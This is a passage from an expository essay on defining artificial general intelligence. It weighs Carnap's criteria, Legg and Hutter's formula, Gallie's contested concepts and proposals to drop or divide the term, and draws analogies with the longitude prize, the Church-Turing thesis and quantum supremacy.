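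Chen illustrates the scoring with IQ tests. As a definition of intelligence, an IQ score is fairly exact, and psychologists have found it very fruitful in research on people. But it is not very similar to the ordinary concept, since it doesn't apply to infants or dogs. Average scores have also risen by something like 5 to 25 points a generation, and many scholars don't believe that people have become that much more intelligent. The definition may not be fruitful for machines, because developers can train a system to do well on the test and on little else. Chen even marks it down on simplicity, because a score is a weighted average over many subtests, which the testers then adjust to fit the scores of other people, even though "what IQ tests measure" is a short phrase.

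Chen and Wang both judge definitions by whether they are fruitful, but they chose different ones as best, partly because they had different purposes. Wang wanted to know what to build, so he calls a definition fruitful if it guides design. Chen wanted to compare people with machines, so he calls a definition fruitful if researchers can test it at a reasonable cost and the results carry over to the real world.

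Even if everyone agreed on the scores, they would still need to decide how much weight to give each criterion. Pinder, drawing on the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, suggests that the weights depend on one's aim. Someone improving a concept for use in science should put fruitfulness before similarity, and someone trying to understand an unclear concept should do the reverse. But this replaces the disagreement about AGI with a disagreement about aims. Without weights, the criteria settle a comparison only when one definition does at least as well as the other on all four. They can also rule out absurd proposals, such as Chen's example of defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but has nothing to do with intelligence.

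### Legg and Hutter's formula

The most exact definition on offer is the one that Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed in *Universal Intelligence*:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Υ(π) is the score of an agent π, which could be a person, a program or a robot. The score is a weighted sum of the reward V(π, μ) that the agent can expect in each environment μ. Each weight depends on K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1.

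The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as intelligence tests do. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10. A more complicated formula also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and then gives 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on a test.

A simplified version with three environments shows how the sum works. In the switching game, the agent earns a reward each time it does the opposite of what it did last. In the slide game, it can rest at the bottom of a slide for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and collect a much larger one on the way down, so it has to plan one step ahead. Both games are adapted from Legg and Hutter. The third environment is chess. The complexities and rewards below are invented, and the rewards are scaled so that a perfect player earns 1.

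| Environment | K | Weight, 2^(−K) | Learner's reward | Chess machine's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching game | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Slide game | 5 | 1/32 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner is a simple program that learns easy patterns but fails at chess. Its score is 0.8/8 + 0.64/32 + 0 = 0.12. The chess machine plays chess perfectly and can do nothing else, so it scores 1/1024, or about 0.001. By this measure, the learner is more than a hundred times as intelligent. Legg and Hutter think Deep Blue would likewise score very low because it can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

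That is a good result for a definition of general intelligence, but the same weights also mean that practically everything people do for a living happens in environments that hardly count. A real description of chess would take far more than 10 bits, and a description of a hospital or a court of law would take vastly more. If two agents did equally well in very simple games, they could get almost the same score even if one was a brilliant surgeon and the other couldn't hold a conversation. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether a human would score all that well compared with some learning algorithms. The formula may therefore be less similar to the ordinary concept than the sentence it came from, which mentions only achieving goals in a wide range of environments.

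The formula also depends on a choice that the notation doesn't show, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose we pick a reference machine that has the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes 1 bit to describe and the other two games take 5 and 7. The learner now scores 0.8/32 + 0.64/128 = 0.03 and the chess machine scores 0.5, which reverses their order. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change which agent is more intelligent. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple, but they say nobody has found an elegant way to single out the right machine.

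A worse problem for using the formula is that no computer can work out K in general. To know that a 50-bit program is the shortest description of something, you have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will run for a very long time without producing anything, and Turing showed that there is no general method for telling which will eventually stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Researchers can test an agent in a sample of environments or restrict the range of environments. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) also considers restating the definition with the Speed Prior, a weighting that accounts for computing time. Each of these changes makes the measure easier to use but replaces the definition with a somewhat different one.

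Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test. They compare it with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, and nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. But if they had defined randomness as passing some list of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore think researchers should keep the definition and look for better tests. This is a strong argument against defining AGI by a fixed list of benchmarks, which developers can train for, but it doesn't show that their formula is the ideal that better tests should approach.

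Wang thinks Legg and Hutter's definition isn't similar enough to the ordinary concept of intelligence, because the formula doesn't account for how much computing an agent uses. An agent that tried every possibility and picked the best would score very well, but he doesn't think people would call it intelligent. Legg and Hutter had considered adding a limit on resources and called it "either superfluous, or wrong", since we don't normally judge how intelligent something is relative to the resources it uses. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit. But he doesn't call their definition wrong. He admires its exactness and simplicity, and thinks it does less well on similarity and fruitfulness.

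The Charter's definition has nearly the opposite strengths. It is inexact, partly because there are many ways to measure "most economically valuable work", but an economist could already start applying it by listing occupations and comparing machines with the people who do them. Suppose a judge gives the formula 3 out of 10 for similarity, 9 for exactness, 5 for fruitfulness and 5 for simplicity, and gives the Charter 6, 3, 4 and 8. With equal weights, the formula scores higher, 22 to 21. If similarity counts double, the Charter scores higher, 27 to 25. Chen's rule that a definition shouldn't be seriously deficient on any of the four requirements avoids some of this arithmetic, but if applied strictly it might rule out both definitions.

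Judges could also disagree about that 5 for fruitfulness. Carnap mentions theorems in his criterion, and many theorems are connected with the formula. Hutter had already described AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score, and mathematicians have proved that it eventually performs as well as possible in any environment where a general agent can. That makes the formula fruitful on Carnap's account, but it may not be on Chen's, because nobody can run the test.

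### Whether a replacement changes the subject

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that an exact replacement does not solve the original problem. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder reconstructs the argument with the example of warmth. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that one of them rather than the other is mistaken, so it seems the plate can't really be either. The puzzle doesn't arise if we speak only of temperature, because the thermometer gives a single temperature and at least one of them has misjudged it. But in Strawson's phrase, to bring in the scientific concept is "to change the subject", because the puzzle was about warmth, and we still don't know where the argument went wrong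 or why it seemed convincing.

People have puzzles like this about AI. Someone watches a model solve a problem that defeated experts and then fail at something a child could do, and is inclined both to call it intelligent and to deny that it is. Telling them that GPT-5 scored 57 per cent across ten areas won't help much, because they wanted to know why "intelligent" seems both to fit and not to fit, and what to make of a mind, if it is one, with such an odd mixture of abilities.

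Carnap answered that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for others. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, an instrument made for that purpose, and nobody accuses the bacteriologist of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly. The philosopher Patrick Maher, whom Pinder quotes, pointed out that the bacteriologist never had a problem about pocketknives, and that someone who did would learn nothing about it from a microtome.

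So the objection works against some uses of a definition and not others. An engineer who wants to know whether this year's system is better than last year's can use an exact measure and ignore the ordinary concept. But Gopnik's claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence is about the ordinary concept, so offering a new definition doesn't answer it. Changing the subject is most damaging when someone establishes a result using the new concept and announces it in the old words. A company would do this if it met its own definition of AGI and let the public believe it had achieved something more.

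Maher had a better defence, which was to use the two concepts side by side. One works out an answer with the exact concept, then translates the reasoning into ordinary terms to see whether it still convinces. Legg and Hutter's formula gives Deep Blue a very low score because the machine fails at easy things outside chess. In ordinary terms, a machine that can't manage even simple new tasks isn't generally intelligent, which seems right. The formula also implies that skill at complicated work hardly matters, which is unconvincing when put that way. Pinder thinks the method can be useful but notes that it keeps the old concept, whereas Strawson was attacking the idea that replacing the concept could solve a philosophical problem.

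### Judging fruitfulness before an AGI exists

One can judge similarity, exactness and simplicity by reading a definition and thinking about cases, but fruitfulness is harder to judge. Chen says that we can only find out in the future whether a definition is truly fruitful, by seeing how many scientific theories come to connect with it. Carnap described psychologists who had defined a quantity exactly, by specifying tests, and expected to find laws linking it to other quantities. They found none and eventually discarded the concept.

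Theorems can supply some evidence before a system exists, because proving them doesn't require building it. Turing's exact account of computation led to important results before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. The theorems about AIXI are weaker evidence of the same sort, because no computer could run AIXI and it is unclear how much we can learn from them about agents that somebody could build.

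A definition may also prove fruitful by helping people build things, and here Wang can point to NARS. But a definition can give a project clear guidance towards something that doesn't work well. The systems that Brockman and Huang had in mind when they announced AGI came from training large networks on text, which isn't the approach Wang's definition supports. He wrote in 2019 that such methods have trouble learning bit by bit, in real time, as new information arrives. He could consistently say that they succeed at a different goal from his. But then only people who already share his goal can find his definition fruitful, which makes fruitfulness a poor way to persuade anyone else.

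The most useful evidence would probably come from measuring existing machines. Suppose the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues give to many different models predicted something outside the ten areas, such as how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar job. That would be a reason to think the definition captures something real. But if the amount of computing used to train a model predicted this just as well, the ten areas would add very little.

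This kind of check requires a definition that treats AGI as a matter of degree. Carnap thought that quantities are generally more fruitful than comparisons such as "warmer", and comparisons more fruitful than concepts that only sort things into classes. The Charter's definition only sorts machines into those that are AGI and those that aren't, so until a machine meets it, researchers can't find out what else tends to be true of AGIs. One machine that met it wouldn't help much, since a single case can't establish a law. But the definition is easy to turn into a quantity, the share of paid work at which a system outperforms people, and researchers could already study what rises and falls with that share.

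## The view that the dispute cannot be settled and the term should be dropped or divided

Carnap's criteria can rank definitions of AGI only for people who want to use the term for the same purpose, and those who argue about AGI often don't. Some writers conclude that more evidence will never settle the dispute. A few of them would drop the term, and others would divide it into several terms that people could apply separately.

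### Gallie's contested concepts

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gave the best-known account of words that people never stop arguing about. Two people who disagree about whether a picture is an oil painting can examine the paint, because they agree about what an oil painting is, but they may not agree about what a work of art is. Gallie tried to explain why some arguments of this second kind never end and why it can be reasonable to continue them. Earlier philosophers had usually tried to discover a meaning that everyone must accept, or to propose one that everyone might adopt.

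He imagined a sport rather like skittles, with no scores and no judges. The champions are the team that plays best, but one team bowls fast, another bowls straight and another relies on spin. At any moment one team has the most supporters, but the other teams' supporters still call their own side the true champions and try to win people over.

Gallie listed five conditions for a concept to be essentially contested, and two more to distinguish such a concept from one that is merely confused.

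| Gallie's condition | Does "AGI" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The term credits something with a valued achievement | Mostly. Companies announce AGI as a triumph, though a forecaster may treat it only as a threshold |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes. They include reasoning, learning and working without supervision |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes. Chollet puts learning first, and OpenAI's Charter puts paid work first |
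| What counts can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict | Yes. Common definitions have already dropped physical skills |
| Each side knows that others contest its use, and defends it against theirs | Researchers do, but many newspaper readers probably don't |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example, the "exemplar" | Doubtful |
| Competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved | Doubtful |

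A critic could say that fans of fast bowling and fans of straight bowling admire different things and need two words. Gallie answered that all the teams learned the game by imitating the same earlier team, which is the exemplar. They all accept that team as a model of how to play, but they weigh its strengths differently. For democracy, the exemplar is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Some people think its main lesson is that a majority can remove a government, while others emphasise equal access to office or constant participation by citizens.

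Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, makes the exemplar central to the theory of essentially contested concepts. The Christian Right and the Christian Left in the United States can't settle their differences by taking two new names, because each claims to be the true heir of the Bible and Jesus. He writes that they are fighting over "who gets to keep the family silver". Other philosophers, including Ernest Gellner, doubted that anyone could reliably tell a contested concept from a confused one.

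Human intelligence is the obvious exemplar for AGI, but LeCun and his co-authors deny that it is general. Those who accept it as an exemplar mostly use it as a sample. They ask whether a machine resembles people in the right respects, as a chemist compares an unknown liquid with water. This comparison doesn't require the machine to have inherited anything from people.

The research tradition is a better candidate. The aim of human-level AI goes back at least to the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave the field its name. Most people think this tradition had not produced an AGI before 2026, and it may not have done so since. But Gallie counted demands and aspirations as part of the democratic tradition, so an unfulfilled aim may be enough. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue as members of this tradition when they accuse companies of abandoning the term's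 older meaning. But an economist who uses "AGI" in a forecast of wages doesn't need to care about the aims of 1955, and would lose nothing by choosing another word.

This suggests offering the two sides separate words. A labour economist and a psychologist who studies learning might each accept one and be satisfied, in which case they were only confused about what the other meant. Brockman and his critics probably wouldn't be satisfied, because they are arguing about whether OpenAI has done what the field set out to do. "AGI" therefore seems to be contested in some arguments and merely ambiguous in others.

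*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* leaves open whether there is a shared exemplar, and predicts only that evidence about what machines can do won't end the disagreement by itself. That is probably right, but it is equally true of ambiguous words. Studying rivers, for example, won't settle whether "bank" means the side of a river or a place to keep money. Whether a word is ambiguous or contested matters because the remedies differ. It makes sense to divide an ambiguous word, but Gallie's last condition is a reason to keep a contested one, since his fast bowlers became so good partly by trying to win over the supporters of other teams. Something similar may have happened with AGI. Chollet's insistence on learning led to the ARC-AGI puzzles, on which AI companies now compete. However, Gallie allowed that such competition could do more harm than good.

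### Values inside the definitions

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that "intelligence" is a thick concept, which means that it both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. They think that anyone who defines AGI also takes a view about which machines are worth building, often while appearing to settle a technical question.

Paid work is their clearest case. A nursery worker and a parent may do much the same things for a child, but only the nursery worker earns a wage, and a definition based on economic value can easily leave out the parent. *Levels of AGI* excludes physical tasks without explaining why, although checking whether a robot has made coffee is no harder than checking whether a model has written a good essay. Most definitions assess a single system, but one could also ask whether machines match what a company, or the whole of humanity,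 can do together. Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever they are. Someone who thought that intelligence included judging which goals are worth having might try to build a machine that could object to a bad assignment.

The paper also doubts that *Levels of AGI* is as neutral as it appears. The grid offers a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but the best language for one purpose may not be the best for the others. *Levels of AGI* also rejects a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million, partly because the test might encourage dangerous systems. That reason is sensible, but it concerns safety rather than what general intelligence is.

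The argument is convincing about paid work and less so about goals. People call a successful swindler intelligent without approving of the swindle, so Legg and Hutter may just have been following ordinary usage. Values can also help shape a definition without making it a bad one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues agree, and want people to state those values so that others can dispute them.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that AGI is a poor main goal for the field. They say the shared term makes people think they share an aim. Because that aim is vague, researchers can count almost any result as progress, which makes bad experiments easier. Its technical-sounding name also hides the values in it. Money or luck can make a goal popular even when it has little merit. Developers who promise a system that does everything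 can put off deciding what it is for, and the people it will affect usually have no say.

The paper proposes replacing the single goal of AGI with many specific goals, spreading computing power more evenly among different approaches, and involving users and experts from other fields in choosing what to pursue. If the field must have a single goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings. This goal is at least as vague as AGI and at least as disputed. The paper would answer that there are established ways to find out whether a tool helps the patients or students who use it.

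The same paper concedes that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of these problems, but argues that "intelligence" and "generality" will keep attracting hype however carefully researchers define them. Many of the faults it describes, such as chasing the top score on a popular benchmark, are common throughout machine learning, so it isn't clear how much would improve if researchers gave up on AGI. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to AGI as a milestone because they think AI's important effects will depend on its gradual spread, not on a sudden breakthrough.

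In a post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston. She thinks richer scientific ideas can explain whatever it once explained. The blog responds that AGI is an economic term. If so, the term might be useful to investors even if it is useless to scientists.

### A replacement term

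Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues would replace AGI with another goal. They say the field's goal must be feasible, with a clear way to measure progress toward it, and its definition must be consistent, so anything described as general must really be general.

They reject every definition they list. They call the well-educated-adult standard of Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent, because they don't think human cognition is general. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, because no agent with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They list the Charter's wording twice, as inconsistent because it covers only paid work, and as impossible to assess because the set of tasks keeps growing.

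Some of these verdicts are harsh. Legg and Hutter's formula is a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. The charge of inconsistency is mostly about a name, and it would disappear if Hendrycks and colleagues had called their standard "adult-level AI".

The proposed replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. The measure is how fast the system learns.

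This definition easily passes the consistency test, since it doesn't claim to be general. Taken literally, it fails the feasibility test, because two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no machine can learn to beat a careful person at it. The paper's abstract instead refers to exceeding humans at "anything important that we can do", which may avoid this problem but requires somebody to decide what is important. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't define "utility" either, and says that the choice hardly affects its argument.

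The dispute affects whether anyone can measure progress. Suppose one system learns Spanish in 1 hour and bookkeeping in 10, while another takes 4 hours to learn each. If the two skills count equally, the first system averages 5.5 hours and the second averages 4, so the second is faster. If Spanish counts nine times as much as bookkeeping, the first system's average falls to 1.9 hours while the second's stays at 4, so the first is faster. Speed of learning is worth measuring, but someone still has to choose the tasks and their weights, and that choice was much of the trouble with the Charter.

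### Dividing the term

In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI systems could only do things like filter spam, the differences between these ideas hardly mattered. Now that systems have met some people's definitions and fall far short of others', two people who discuss AGI may be picturing quite different machines.

Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, denied in early 2026 that AGI had arrived. She asked for clearer milestones and recommends that people name the one they mean. Her examples are AI that fully automates AI research, AI that is as adaptable as humans, AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips, and AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

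Others divide AGI by ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) separates ten mental faculties and says that a system which lags behind people in any of them can't match the generality of human intelligence. But it also says that researchers still have much to learn about what such a weakness would mean in real use. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise say that their scores don't directly predict automation. A list of abilities is therefore useful for comparing machines with people, but someone who wants to know what will happen next would do better with Toner's milestones.

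AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives an example of separate reports. It notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, and compares GPT-6 Astra with existing tests one at a time. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out its goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. These figures are more informative than the word "AGI", though the reader still has to work out which set-up is closer to the intended use.

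Consider how this would work for an ordinary prediction: "Companies will have AGI by 2030, and most office workers will lose their jobs." The speaker might mean that by 2030 there will be a system that

- does today's office tasks as well as the people who do them now,
- learns a new task as quickly as a new employee,
- remembers what it has learned,
- works for weeks without supervision, and
- costs less than a salary.

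Each of these could turn out to be false while the others were true. If the system did today's tasks but couldn't learn new ones, employers would still need people whenever the work changed, and the prediction about jobs would look much weaker. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a LessWrong response to Toner's piece of the same title, says an advantage of specific terms is that events can more easily prove a theory wrong.

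The translation does lose some of the original sentence's meaning. The original suggested that the abilities would arrive together, perhaps because one advance would produce them all. A sixth claim can restore that. It is harder to restore the way "AGI" covered whatever else the job turned out to need, because no finite list can do that. For example, a system might have every ability on the list but be unable to tell when a customer is lying. The speaker would probably have expected an AGI to manage that too, but nobody thought to include it.

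Specific terms don't guarantee clear thinking either. In expert surveys cited by *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. The experts gave full automation of labour an even chance only by 2116. AI's progress since then has made both dates look outdated, but the 69-year gap is still striking. Both phrases are fairly specific, and the two questions sound nearly the same because a job consists largely of tasks.

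### Reasons to keep the word

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone driving there from the other side of the country doesn't need to know exactly where it begins until they get close. A vague word can therefore be a useful guide for a long time. Toner would agree, since her cloud comparison is almost the same, but she thinks we have now arrived, and at that point we need a more precise term. Someone who thinks that today's systems are still far from anything worth calling AGI can reasonably go on using the word as Irving describes.

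People also keep using the word "democracy", although they have argued about its meaning for much longer. It would be absurd to give up the word because politicians abuse it. But election officials don't need to define democracy to count votes, because electoral law has more specific rules. The example supports keeping "AGI" for general discussion and using narrower terms wherever action depends on the definition.

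*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already call for stronger precautions when a model has specific dangerous capabilities, not when it becomes AGI. Those frameworks would need little change if everyone dropped the term. The same review describes policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Advisers who define AGI differently could appear to disagree about policy when they are planning for different systems.

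Dropping the term is harder where laws and contracts already use it. Researchers can stop saying "AGI", but a court may still have to decide whether a company has built it, and will get little help from experts who have abandoned the question. Old forecasts also use the term. If a forecaster predicted AGI by 2030 and defined it, people can still check the prediction. Without a definition, they could never have checked it properly, and keeping the term won't help.

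### Whether any definition is incorrect

Gallie held that no single use of a contested term "can be set up as the correct or standard use", but he did not think all uses were equally good. He imagined someone who supports one team but already half admires a rival team's fast bowlers. A brilliant performance shows this person more fully what speed can do, and they change sides. The change is reasonable given what they already valued, even if committed supporters of other teams are impressed but don't switch.

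Arguments about AGI can work like this. Suppose someone favours the Charter's definition but suspects that learning matters too. Working with an office system that retains nothing gives them a good reason to change sides, even if it doesn't persuade an employer who only wants to cut the wage bill.

Some definitions are wrong on this view. Hereditary rule in which the people have no say isn't democracy, because the democratic tradition consists largely of resistance to such rule. A commenter in the forum discussion *AGI is Here* likewise thinks the contrast with narrow AI rules out some definitions of AGI. Gallie's account therefore implies that no definition of AGI is uniquely correct, but it allows that some are incorrect.

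People who divide the term no longer need a correct definition of "AGI", but they still have to define the terms that replace it. Someone who replaces "AGI" with "AI that is as adaptable as humans", for example, has to say which humans and how long the machine has to adapt.

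## Does it matter that no example exists? Three things defined in advance

People who replace "AGI" with several narrower terms still have to define those terms, often before any machine fits them. According to the goat-stag argument, no such definition can be correct, because what doesn't exist has no nature to describe. But people have defined things before any example existed. In 1714 the British Parliament specified what would count as finding longitude at sea. In the 1930s logicians defined what a machine could compute before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. In 2012 a physicist named a threshold that no quantum computer had reached. People argued afterwards in all three cases, but seldom because there had been no example.

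### The longitude prize

A sailor can work out latitude from the height of the sun at noon. Longitude, the position east or west, is harder, but a sailor could work it out from a clock set to the time at home. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so if the clock reads three in the afternoon when the sun is highest, the ship is 45 degrees west of home. In 1714 no clock kept good enough time on a rolling ship.

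The Longitude Act of that year offered £10,000 for a method accurate to within one degree, £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree. According to *The Longitude Reward*, the government would pay half the money when most of the commissioners agreed that the method worked up to eighty nautical miles from shore, and the other half if it stayed accurate on a voyage to the West Indies. The method also had to be "practicable and useful at sea".

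Half a degree is two minutes of time, so on a six-week voyage a clock could drift by about three seconds a day. It could drift by more if the drift was steady, because the navigator could allow for it.

John Harrison, a carpenter who taught himself clockmaking, met this standard with his fourth timekeeper, a large watch. His son William took it to Jamaica in 1761. Once its steady drift was allowed for, the watch was about five seconds out on arrival, an error of roughly one nautical mile. The commissioners, by now known as the Board of Longitude, replied that nobody knew Jamaica's longitude well enough to check the result, and that one good result could be luck. For the second trial, in 1764, they sent astronomers ahead to establish the longitude of Barbados. The watch was 39 seconds out, about a third of the error allowed for the full prize.

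The Board agreed that this was accurate enough but still withheld the money, because it wasn't convinced that the watch was practicable. Harrison had taken years to make one watch, and the navy had hundreds of ships. In 1765 Parliament passed a new Act that offered him half the prize for explaining how the watch worked, and the rest once it was clear that others could be made. Harrison thought this changed the rules. He explained the watch and received the first half, and another watchmaker made a copy that James Cook took to the Pacific. But the Board never awarded Harrison the second half, and in 1773 Parliament voted him £8,750 instead.

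Both sides had a case, because the Act didn't specify whether a method was "practicable" if one man could make it work or only if ordinary watchmakers could. The half-degree clause caused much less trouble, because once astronomers had established where Barbados was, anyone could calculate a method's error by subtraction. Parliament seems to have learned from this. According to a bookseller's description on AbeBooks, a further Act in 1774 halved the rewards and described in great detail the trials a timekeeper had to pass.

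Nobody ever showed that the 1714 definition was wrong, and the lack of an example did it no harm. The argument continued even when the Board had the watch to examine. Something similar may be true of GPT-6 Astra. Everyone can use it, and people still disagree about whether it is AGI.

The Charter's definition of AGI has no numerical threshold like the Longitude Act's half a degree, and its phrase "most economically valuable work" is about as loose as the Act's "practicable and useful". A threshold can prevent arguments about whether a machine has met a definition, but it doesn't make the definition a good one. Hendrycks and colleagues set theirs at 100 per cent, yet people who accept GPT-5's score of 57 per cent can still doubt that it measures general intelligence. In 1714, by contrast, everyone agreed about what longitude was and lacked only a way of finding it at sea. The $100 billion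 profit that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered is as easy to apply as half a degree, but hardly anyone would accept it as an account of general intelligence.

### Computation before computers

In the early 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations. Logicians had an informal idea of what such a person could calculate by following fixed rules, with unlimited paper and time but no ingenuity. They wanted an exact definition of the functions anyone could calculate this way.

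Logicians could already rule out some definitions of a calculable function. Addition is repeated counting, multiplication is repeated addition, and raising to a power is repeated multiplication. Functions built up in steps like these are now called primitive recursive. In the 1920s, Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that moves up to the next operation as its input grows, so it eventually outgrows every function built this way. A patient person could still calculate it by following rules. It would therefore have been wrong to define the calculable functions as the primitive recursive ones, and this could be shown with only pencil and paper.

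Early in 1934 the American logician Alonzo Church suggested to Kurt Gödel that the calculable functions were exactly those he could define in his λ-calculus, a notation for calculating by substituting expressions into one another. Gödel called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". He wanted instead to state the properties everyone agreed calculation had as axioms and see what followed. He probably accepted Church's mathematics, but it is hard to see from the rules of the λ-calculus why they should cover everything a person could calculate with a pencil.

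Later that year Gödel gave his own definition, using systems of equations, and Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that it covered the same functions as the λ-calculus. When Church published his thesis in 1936, he stated it in terms of Gödel's recursive functions, probably because of Gödel's doubts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church*. Gödel still wasn't persuaded, even though one of the definitions was his.

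Alan Turing, working independently in England, started from the person doing the calculation. He argued that such a person

- can tell apart only a limited number of symbols,
- can take in only a limited stretch of paper at once,
- can be in only a limited number of states of mind, and
- decides each step from the present state of mind and the symbols in view.

Turing then described a simple machine with a paper tape that could copy each of these steps. If he was right about how a person calculates, the machine could calculate whatever the person could. According to ProofWiki's *Church's Thesis*, Gödel accepted the thesis only after seeing this work. Gödel later wrote that Turing had put it beyond doubt that this was the correct definition of mechanical computability.

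Turing also proved that his machines could calculate the same functions as the λ-calculus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* points out that the two definitions look very different. Arbitrary definitions would agree about every function only by a remarkable coincidence, so the agreement is evidence that Church and Turing were describing something that was there before they defined it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because two definitions can agree by leaving out the same thing. That may be why Gödel wasn't convinced until he saw an argument that nothing was missing.

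Another logician, Emil Post, published almost the same analysis as Turing in 1936 and objected to calling the result a definition. He thought it was a hypothesis about what people can calculate, and that calling it a definition would hide the need to keep testing it.

Logicians judged definitions of computation, and rejected some, before there were general-purpose computers. But they had many examples of calculation, from long division to Ackermann's function, so they were much better placed than biologists trying to define life from a single example. They didn't need a machine because they were defining something people already did. This helps the case for defining AGI in advance only if people already have general intelligence, which Gopnik and LeCun deny.

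### Trapping a vague concept

The logician Georg Kreisel showed in 1967 how one can sometimes prove that an exact definition fits a vague concept. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces the later influence of his "squeezing argument", which concerned logical validity. Intuitively, a sentence is valid if it is true whatever the world is like, as with "if all dogs bark and Rex is a dog, then Rex barks". For sentences built from words like "and", "not", "all" and "some", the argument has three steps.

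1. If the standard rules of logic prove a sentence, it is valid in the intuitive sense, because each rule is plainly safe.
2. If a sentence is valid in the intuitive sense, it is true in every structure that mathematicians can build from sets, because a structure in which it was false would be a counterexample.
3. If a sentence is true in every such structure, the standard rules prove it. Gödel had proved this in 1929.

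Each step leads to the next and the last leads back to the first, so the provable sentences, the intuitively valid sentences and the sentences true in every structure are all the same. Intuitive validity was a vague concept, but it cannot cover different sentences from the two exact concepts. Smith (2010) concludes in *Squeezing arguments* that some concepts we explain only roughly still apply to an entirely definite set of things.

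In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (Smith, 2010), the same philosopher defends a similar argument about computation. It holds that every recursive function is calculable by rules, and that whatever a person can calculate by rules, a very general kind of machine can calculate too. Mathematicians have proved that such machines calculate only recursive functions, so the functions calculable by rules would be exactly the recursive ones, as Church's thesis says. Smith admits that few people think the thesis can be proved. *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis*, by Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar G., raises three objections to the argument. One of the two had already argued that the thesis is false because human minds can do more than any Turing machine.

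In a 2016 exchange in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, Timothy Chow pointed out that even a successful squeeze is only partly mathematical. People must first agree that the informal concept lies between the two exact ones, and no theorem can establish that.

One could try the same argument with AGI. Most people would call a machine AGI if it could learn and do everything that any person can, from no more experience than a person needs. At the other end, a machine that can do only one kind of task isn't AGI, because researchers introduced the term to exclude such machines. These two limits show that some definitions are incorrect, such as one that counts a chess program as AGI. But nothing closes the gap between the limits, whereas Gödel's theorem closed the one in Kreisel's argument. Astra, the machine people are actually arguing about, falls inside the gap, as do a machine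 with the abilities of an average adult and the office machine that forgets everything between sessions.

### Quantum supremacy

"Quantum supremacy", a term from physics, may be the closest of the three cases to AGI. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and for some problems it should be far faster than an ordinary computer. In *Quantum computing and the entanglement frontier*, Preskill (2012) looked forward to an era of quantum supremacy, when quantum computers would perform tasks that ordinary digital computers can't. No machine was close to doing so. Preskill didn't know whether controlling large quantum systems was merely "really, really hard" or "ridiculously hard", in which case it might take centuries.

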